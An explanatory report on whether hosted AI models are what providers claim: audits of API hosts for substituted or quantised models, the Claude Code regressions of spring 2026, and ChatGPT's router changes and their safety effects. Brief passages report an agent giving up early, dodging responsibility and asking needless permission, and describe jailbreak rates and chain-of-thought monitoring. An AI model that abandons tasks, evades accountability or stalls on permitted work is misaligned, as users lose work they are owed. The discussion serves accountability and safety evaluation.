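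A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. This test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder variant that compares characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap for a different model, except swaps between Llama models, where its power could drop to about 75 percent.

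Cai and colleagues got worse results from almost the same set-up. Their test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. It worked on larger models until the simulated host mixed answers from the original and 8-bit versions. When only a fifth came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the host about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Other checks were no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers that can usually tell one model's prose from another's were right about 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing, and benchmark scores hardly changed.

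Newer methods detect outright swaps more reliably. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and detected all 155 substitutions in its trials without wrongly flagging any of 16 endpoints serving the advertised model. Quantisation remains harder to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit of a very small Qwen model recognised 4-bit answers on 42 percent of queries with a prompt that allows varied replies, but on only 6 percent with a more predictable prompt, barely above its false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

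### What the audits found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and 11 endpoints matched neither. At the strict 1 percent level they used, chance would account for fewer than one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every one. Together AI was also one of only two hosts that disclosed changes that could alter answers, in its case quantisation, so either the tested endpoints weren't quantised or the test missed it. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and adds that no host saw the results before publication.)

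Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. But Perplexity's answers also looked unusually similar to one another, which a host can cause by lowering the temperature without changing the weights. These results are now out of date, since hosts change their software often and have moved on to other models.

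*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025), a smaller audit, compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with versions of the model quantised to known degrees. The researchers collected the hosts' answers to 2,000 prompts, with random sampling turned off. They ran each answer through their own 16-bit copy and measured, at each position, how much higher the copy scored its top token than the token in the answer. Then they did the same for answers from versions they had quantised themselves. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, and think this probably explains much of the gap.

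The most alarming results concern "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that mostly offer closed models such as GPT-5 to people who can't reach or afford the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with a library of known models, and 11 endpoints matched a model other than the one on sale. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked like an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so cost-cutting probably doesn't explain those substitutions.

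The resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 37 percent of questions from a US medical licensing test correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own endpoint. The drop was nearly the same at all three resellers. The fingerprint had matched the right model at each of them, so an identity check would not have detected the problem.

The same endpoints looked safer than Google's on jailbreaks. Under one attack, their harmfulness score was about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official model. Lost ability may explain some of this difference, as with pruned models, because the score is higher for answers that are both harmful and valid. Under another attack, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored slightly worse than the official version, at 0.04 compared with 0.02.

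### Faults that look like cheating

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began checking hosts because Kimi K2 behaved inconsistently from host to host and customers had no easy way to find out, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The check concentrates on tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to run a search or edit a file. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the software replays Moonshot's prompts at a host and compares the results with a record of when and how the model called tools on the official service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity.

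A host can score that badly even with the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a developer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, the serving program, and sent it Moonshot's test. The vLLM copy made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service.

Most of the problem was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text a model reads. vLLM was silently dropping an instruction to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often wrote plain text when it should have called a tool. Another mismatch turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt. vLLM also discarded valid tool calls whose labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. With the template fixed, the copy made about 1,000 valid calls and more than 300 invalid ones. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own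 service blocks such calls with an extra component.

Moonshot's later investigation also found many innocent causes. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints about Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, but it reports widespread gaps between the official service and other hosts too. Moonshot responded with six checks. One uses competition maths problems with very long answers, which can expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their software. Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it benefits when other hosts look unreliable, but its engineers did help repair vLLM.

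Other innocent explanations include watermarks, cached answers to similar questions, and a busy host that diverts requests to a less loaded version of the model. An equality test can't distinguish any of these from deliberate quantisation. The effect can be harmful even when the cause is innocent, since a customer's agent fails just as badly if the fault is in the template.

None of the audits of open-weight hosts shows whether safety suffered, because nobody counted refusals. Gao and colleagues used encyclopaedia text, code and ordinary chat, Karvonen and colleagues measured token choices, and Moonshot's six checks cover settings, images, maths, tool calls and coding. Even proof that a host had quantised a model wouldn't show that safety suffered, since quantisation can increase or decrease refusals.

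### How many prompts a safety check needs

Counting refusals takes many more answers than an equality test. An equality test uses every token of every answer, whereas a refusal test gets one yes or no from each. Let *p*₁ be the original's refusal rate and *p*₂ the host's. To notice the difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, an auditor needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

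prompts for each version. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 99 to 98 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts. The original would comply with about 23 of them and the host's version with about 46.

| Fall in refusal rate | Prompts per version |
| --- | --- |
| 99% to 90% | about 100 |
| 99% to 95% | about 280 |
| 99% to 98% | about 2,300 |
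| 99.9% to 99.8% | about 23,500 |

A test of ordinary size can therefore miss a doubling of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues used two standard sets, one with 100 harmful requests and one with 50. A set of 100 can reliably detect a drop in safe answers from 99 to about 90 percent, but not a much smaller one. Asking the same 100 requests 23 times each doesn't fix this, because the formula assumes independent results and a model tends to treat a request similarly each time.

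An auditor can use fewer prompts by sending the same ones to both versions and looking only at those where the verdict changed. About 800 prompts are enough if every change is a lost refusal. Most of that saving disappears if the altered model also refuses prompts that the original answered, as Kaya found with quantised models. Checking many hosts also raises the number needed. If 31 endpoints all served the unaltered model, one or two would fail at the 5 percent level by chance, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this requires about 4,700 prompts per endpoint.

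Generating 2,300 short answers takes little compute, but writing that many distinct harmful requests and judging the answers accurately takes more work, especially since the judge's error rate can easily exceed 1 percent.

### How a host could prove what it runs

A dishonest host can defeat many outside checks. It can recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or serve the genuine model during an audit and alter it a week later. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many stronger methods need either access to the model's internals or a cooperative host.

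The easiest way for a host to cooperate is to publish the precision, chat template, system prompt and default temperature of each endpoint, so that an auditor can build a reference with the same settings. *Token Arena* (2026), a continuous benchmark of endpoints, rewards this disclosure by penalising a difference from the developer's own service only if the host hasn't disclosed it.

A host can also return log probabilities, which record how likely each token was under the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these make frequent checks affordable. Its method requests a single token at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. It only detects changes since the last check, so it would miss a host that served the wrong model from the start.

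Sharing the random seed gives stronger evidence. Many serving programs pick each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so an auditor with the seed and the weights can rerun the text and predict nearly every token. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the host was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost without error. Auditors can run a simpler version today by turning the randomness off, but a host could then use the genuine model only for those requests.

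If a host serves a quantised file, the auditor needs the same file. Quantising a model twice can give slightly different results, which makes it hard to tell whether somebody has altered a file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) therefore recommends that publishers record the hardware and software they used and make quantisation repeatable.

Cryptography can prove that a host ran a particular computation, but proving every request is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove only a small share of requests. They report that this slows the service by less than 1 percent and still catches a host that cheats to save money.

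Secure hardware can let customers check which model handled every request. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights are inside. Cai and colleagues found that, on one chip running Llama 3 8B, this reduced throughput by 15 percent with a single user and by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous users, which is closer to how hosts operate. The customer still needs published software and a known fingerprint of the weights to check the statement against, and has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

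## The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

A developer can also make its product worse while running exactly the weights it promised. Anthropic did this three times in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Claude Code is a layer of software between the user and the model. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that each time the user presses enter, this software combines the message, the conversation so far, relevant files and a system prompt (standing instructions written by Anthropic) into one request to the model. Anthropic can change how the agent behaves by changing what goes into that request.

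Throughout March and April, programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in this layer. The models' weights had not changed, and customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, its interface for other companies' software, were unaffected.

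### Less reasoning by default

At higher effort, Claude Code reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work before it returns to the user. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default.

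Anthropic announced the change in a release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, that called medium effort the "sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". It also explained its reasons in a message inside the program. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium.

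The reversal that Anthropic dates to 7 April reached only some customers that day. According to the release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, high effort became the default again for Team and Enterprise customers and for those using an API key or a cloud provider. Anthropic's own notes confirm that individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got it back in a later version, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. For these Max subscribers, the lower default therefore lasted 49 days instead of 34, and it ended two days after 20 April, the date by which Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues.

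Anthropic gave no figure for how much medium effort reduced quality. Its later figures for other models, reported in @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果*, show that the loss from lower effort depends heavily on the task. On 50 very hard coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 30.9 percent at maximum effort and 11.5 percent at low effort. On a set of difficult exam questions, moving Fable 5.1 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest raised the cost by 46 percent and the score by only half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs. A test of mostly easier tasks can therefore show a slight loss when people with hard tasks see a large one. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* now recommends "xhigh", a level above high, for most coding work.

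### Lost reasoning in idle sessions

Claude's reasoning, including its reasons for earlier edits, normally stays in the conversation for use in later steps. If the user leaves for more than an hour, Anthropic's servers discard their cached copy of the conversation and have to process all of it again when the user returns. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which resuming a 900,000-token conversation would use up a significant part of the user's allowance on the first new message.

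On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user resumed an idle session. A bug made the deletion repeat on every turn for the rest of the session, so the API kept only the latest block of reasoning with each request. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared. The agent kept working, but it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

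The change also cancelled the saving it was meant to produce. A server can reuse a cached conversation only if the new request begins in exactly the same way, so the deletions prevented reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions.

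### An instruction to write less

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write a lot. Anthropic says this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality.

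While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, four days after introducing them. The 3 percent drop is the only loss quantified in the report, and it is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or say how much its scores vary from run to run.

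InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who found that, after the reversal, the prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the limits Anthropic said it had removed. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic deleted the word limits but left more general requests for brevity.

### Why the checks failed

Anthropic's tests did show slightly worse results at medium effort, and the company decided the speed was worth the loss. Its mistake was therefore to underestimate how much users would mind.

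The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with access to the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

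The length limits passed the first evaluations because those evaluations were too narrow. The evaluations may also have included too few tasks. By the formula in the previous section, distinguishing a success rate of 80 percent from one of 77 percent takes about 2,900 tasks per version.

Anthropic eventually found the problems its tests had missed through user reports. It began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, partly because each change affected different users at different times. It credits people who used the program's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce with helping to find the problems.

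The most detailed public complaint was less reliable as a diagnosis. VentureBeat reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed it on 2 April with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude's reasoning became shallower from February onwards, and linked this to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. The three changes in Anthropic's explanation also came too late to account for a decline beginning in February. Other parts of the complaint fit that explanation better. TechRadar reports that the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards. But *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which presents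 the same data, states that most of the January logs were missing and that Claude wrote the analysis.

Anthropic's report showed that at least part of the decline was real, but some observers had earlier doubted that there was much of one. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* cites the researcher Paul Calcraft, who pointed out that widely shared benchmark comparisons used different sets of tasks and that the results had changed little where the tasks overlapped. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before Anthropic's report, raised the possibility that users had become used to a tool that once amazed them.

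### A deliberate trade and two accidents

In its report, Anthropic wrote "We never intentionally degrade our models" and, a few lines later, called the change to medium effort "the wrong tradeoff". The two statements are compatible only if "models" means the weights, because Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort would give somewhat worse results and chose it anyway to save time and tokens. It deliberately reduced the product's quality, though it disclosed the change and users could reverse it. The other two losses were accidental. Anthropic intended the savings but did not expect them to damage the agent's work.

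Whether Anthropic was also trying to save computing power is disputed. It told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. But according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), it acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* attributes changes of this kind to an industry-wide shortage.

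The order in which customers regained high effort is weak evidence for a cost motive. Pro and Max subscribers waited longest, and because they pay a fixed monthly price, shorter reasoning saves Anthropic money on them. But they also have usage limits, which high effort uses up faster, so the delay fits Anthropic's explanation too. And medium effort had also become the default for customers who pay by the token, and Anthropic earns less from them when the model reasons less.

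Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan reports that the company at first implied users were largely to blame, and that several users said they felt "gaslit" and some cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. That criticism applies better to the two accidents than to the effort change, which Anthropic had announced.

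### How far the case bears on safety

The measured loss was in coding quality. Anthropic's report contains no before-and-after figures for refusals, resistance to planted instructions or destructive actions, so it doesn't establish a loss in any of those capabilities.

Nolan cites two outside measurements of code quality. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of its test tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51 percent, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the three changes. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. If accurate, that would be a serious safety-relevant loss, since novice programmers may not notice the flaws. But the figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3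 percent, or to attribute to any one change, without knowing how the team measured it.

An agent that keeps acting after losing its earlier reasoning, as happened in the idle-session bug, is unreliable at any task. For example, an agent might decide not to delete a folder because another program still needs it. If it recorded that only in its reasoning, and the reasoning is lost, it may later see that the folder looks unused and delete it. Nobody has reported such a case from the bug, and in an ordinary session the user might intervene in time. But InfoQ quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

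The effect of lower effort is less clear. The agent checks less of its own work, which makes mistakes more likely, but Anthropic says it is also quicker to ask the user for more context. That could prevent some mistakes if the user is there to answer.

### What Anthropic promised

This was Anthropic's second such report in seven months. The earlier one, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), described three bugs on its servers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 16 percent of that model's requests in the worst hour, and about 30 percent of Claude Code users active in that period received at least one degraded response. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, which sometimes dropped the most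 likely one. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations had also missed problems that users noticed. Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. These measures might not have caught the 2026 faults, because an evaluation that sends requests directly to the API bypasses Claude Code.

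In April 2026, Anthropic made further promises:

- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also have a trial period and a gradual release.
- The automated code reviewer will see more of the related code, and customers will get the improved version.
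- A new account on X, ClaudeDevs, will explain product decisions.

Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes the new account announcing this along with the report.

There is little evidence on whether Anthropic kept its other promises. The return to high effort lasted at least into the next model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) gave the same default in May. Anthropic also announced a later switch to a "lean system prompt" in release notes reproduced in *Compare Versions*, but the announcement doesn't show whether the company ran the promised evaluations first. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes engineers releasing the riskiest changes to employees first in August, as a gradual release requires, but those changes were to the Claude website and desktop app.

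However, BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) relayed a claim in August that Anthropic was running an experiment in which "high" effort behaved like the old "low" for some Claude Code users. The item is 60 words long and includes no measurements. If the claim is true, the experiment would count as a gradual release, but changing what "high" means without telling users would break the promise to explain product decisions.

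## ChatGPT's switch to a cheaper default model

The programmers who lost high effort in Claude Code soon noticed and could turn it back on. In December 2025, OpenAI made a similar change for a far larger and less expert group. ChatGPT stopped automatically using a reasoning model for hard questions from people who used it for free or paid for Go, its cheapest plan. They could still select one, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that most users don't know there are different models to choose from.

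### How the router chose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly picks between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on whether users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals depend on users noticing a bad answer, which they often can't do in medicine or law. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

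Fortune (2025) quotes William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, who dates the idea of routing to around 2018 and says outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 used a router too. Many frequent users disliked GPT-5, finding it had less personality than its predecessor. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

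Routers normally save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model, but ChatGPT's router increased the use of expensive models because few people had been selecting them by hand. Shortly after the launch, Sam Altman said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, a more expensive plan than Go.

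### Reasons for the withdrawal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, ended automatic switching for Free and Go users, and made the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, their default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "To maximize choice" and add that free users can "still" select Thinking from a menu. If they could already do so, as "still" implies, the change removed the automatic option without giving them a new choice.

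WIRED reported other reasons for the switch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI told the magazine that user feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The two explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and leave, but neither shows that the faster answers were as good as the slower ones.

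Cost is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* calls the change a cost-saving measure and argues that OpenAI is counting on free users not to check which model they have, but it cites no internal figures or sources for this. Still, a sevenfold increase in reasoning across hundreds of millions of users must have been expensive, and OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who presumably dislike waiting too. But subscribers may ask harder questions and be more willing to wait, so keeping the router for them also fits OpenAI's explanation.

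A month later, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time in two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings for paying users. It said it did this because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the thinking time in the Extended setting by mistake and took 25 days to restore it.

### Conversations about distress

Gizmodo and The Decoder reported that the December change also removed a safety feature. OpenAI had been using the router to switch conversations to a reasoning model when they showed signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had started with.

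OpenAI had stopped doing this two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 the company began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained, with guidance from mental-health experts, to recognise distress and point people to crisis services. OpenAI said that this version performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" in such conversations, so the router would send them to Instant, which answers faster. By December, free users in distress had been getting an Instant model for about ten weeks.

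In October, ChatGPT continued to reroute sensitive conversations, but the destination changed to GPT-5 Instant. This could still move someone from an older model such as GPT-4o, but it made no difference to free users once an Instant model became their default in December. The December change could still have affected a person in distress if the router would otherwise have sent their question to the reasoning model because it was complex.

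The main evidence on whether people in distress were worse off is OpenAI's claim in October that the two models were equally good. OpenAI's note doesn't include scores or the number of test conversations. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had written that emotional dependence and distress were especially hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare, and that it was still developing reliable benchmarks. As with refusal rates, ruling out a small difference between two models takes thousands of test conversations.

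In December, OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The Decoder's summary doesn't specify what it was compared with. If it was GPT-5 Instant, the higher score would be progress but wouldn't show that the fast model could replace a reasoning model.

### The two models in OpenAI's tests

In OpenAI's tests, the original GPT-5 models differed clearly in other safety-relevant capabilities. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that produced an unsafe answer.

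| Subject of the request | Fast model | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |

OpenAI says that reasoning lets a model follow specific safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them, which would explain the difference. The fast model was also slightly more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), scoring 0.052 to the reasoning model's 0.040. Without web access, it answered 46 percent of short factual questions correctly, compared with 55 percent for the reasoning model.

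The fast model was about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and much less sycophantic. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users. But the fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations low severity. It was also worse at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

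Despite these results, the December change may have had little effect on the safety of the average free conversation, because most free conversations were already going to the fast model. As a rough illustration, if the reasoning model handled 7 percent of jailbreak attempts about non-violent crime before the change and 1 percent after it, the overall share of unsafe answers would rise only from 6.2 to 6.5 percent. Any serious loss would fall mainly on the few conversations that the router would have sent to the reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Instant also replaced the older fast model on the same day, so the actual rates of unsafe answers may have fallen.

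### What a router's mistakes cost

Those few conversations are hard to pick out, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 need the stronger model. A router sends 90 percent of those to the stronger model, along with 1 percent of the other 999,000. It therefore misses 100 conversations that need the stronger model and sends it 9,990 that don't. The router classifies about 99 percent of all conversations correctly, but only about 8 percent of those it sends to the stronger model need it.

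Suppose the stronger model costs ten times as much per conversation as the fast one. The developer can set the router to send more conversations to the stronger model, which catches more of the 1,000 but causes more false alarms. The table compares three router settings with no router and shows the extra cost over using only the fast model.

| Router | Missed | Sent needlessly | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
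| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Catches 80%, misfires on 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 | 2.5% |
| Catches 90%, misfires on 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 9.8% |
| Catches 99%, misfires on 10% | 10 | 99,900 | 91% |

Each conversation that the 90 percent router correctly upgrades costs the developer as much as 109 extra fast conversations, mostly because of false alarms. If a fast conversation costs a tenth of a cent, that is about 11 cents, which is very little to pay for preventing a serious harm but a lot for improving a recipe. The developer pays all of this cost but bears only part of the harm, so it may drop a router that is worth having.

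The first row assumes that nobody selects the stronger model by hand. If 1 percent of users do, and those who need it are no more likely to than anyone else, 990 of the 1,000 still don't get it. A manual option can replace a router only if people recognise when they need the stronger model, which is a lot to expect of someone in a crisis or someone who doesn't know that a medical question is difficult.

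The example also depends on the stronger model doing better. If OpenAI was right in October that its fast model handled distress equally well, routing those conversations to a reasoning model only added cost and delay.

### The free default since December

The fast models continued to improve. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports OpenAI's finding that the May model made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Free users got this improvement without selecting anything. But from March onwards, free users who selected Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that paying users got only after reaching their limit for the full model.

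On 6 August, a week after cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI announced that Luna would become the default model for Free and Go users. They would also get unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. Luna's low running cost probably helped make the unlimited chats affordable. Think also uses Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, so free users in an ordinary chat can make the model think for longer but can't switch to a larger one.

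Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, which handles both quick replies and longer reasoning. OpenAI had planned to combine the two in one model since it launched GPT-5. By the end of October, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web chose how much the model thought, while Business customers had a setting that let ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

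The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised the August change because free users lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The article accepted that the default had improved since the spring but stood by its criticism. Under the original router, a free user's hard question could have reached OpenAI's best reasoning model.

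It is unclear which version of Luna free users got next. OpenAI wrote in its release notes for 7 October that Free and Go users would start to get GPT-6 Luna the following day, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them at the end of the month. According to both sources, free users don't get Sol.

The difference in safety between free and paid users then grew. In late November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT to paying customers only. *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the new model followed the safety rules for teenagers, which cover subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence, 91 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 percent for GPT-6. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* adds that GPT-6.2 resists jailbreaks better but refuses slightly more legitimate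 requests, and that OpenAI has given no date for its release to Free or Go users.

Free users lost no capability in November, because their model stayed the same. But teenagers without a paid account have to wait for a safety improvement that OpenAI already has. It is unclear how much they are missing, because the published comparison is with "GPT-6", which in ChatGPT refers to Sol for paying users and may refer to Luna for free users.

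### Routing risky requests to a weaker model

The Straits Times reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the same safeguards as Anthropic's flagship, Fable, in cybersecurity, biology and the design of AI models. When these safeguards flag a request as risky, they send it to an older, less powerful model. OpenAI had done the opposite for people in distress, sending them to a more capable model because those conversations required better judgement. Anthropic gives up capability for safety because a more capable model's help with something like a cyberattack would be more dangerous.

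The router's mistakes also affect different people. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous and the safeguards are as accurate as the 90 percent router above, 100 dangerous requests reach the strongest model and 9,990 harmless ones get a weaker answer. Many of those harmless requests would come from biologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles what the safeguards look for. A weaker answer is usually more useful to them than a refusal, so Anthropic can accept more false alarms than if it blocked these requests outright.

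The arrangement is safer only if the older model's lack of ability outweighs any weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 resists planted instructions better than Opus 5, so an older model may be easier to manipulate. That would matter most for requests where even the older model has enough knowledge to cause harm.

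## What shorter reasoning costs in safety and oversight

Developers can save money by making a model reason less, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, its chain of thought, helps it get the answer right. It may also help the model recognise a request it should refuse, and it gives the developer something to read when checking for misbehaviour.

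### Why developers shorten reasoning

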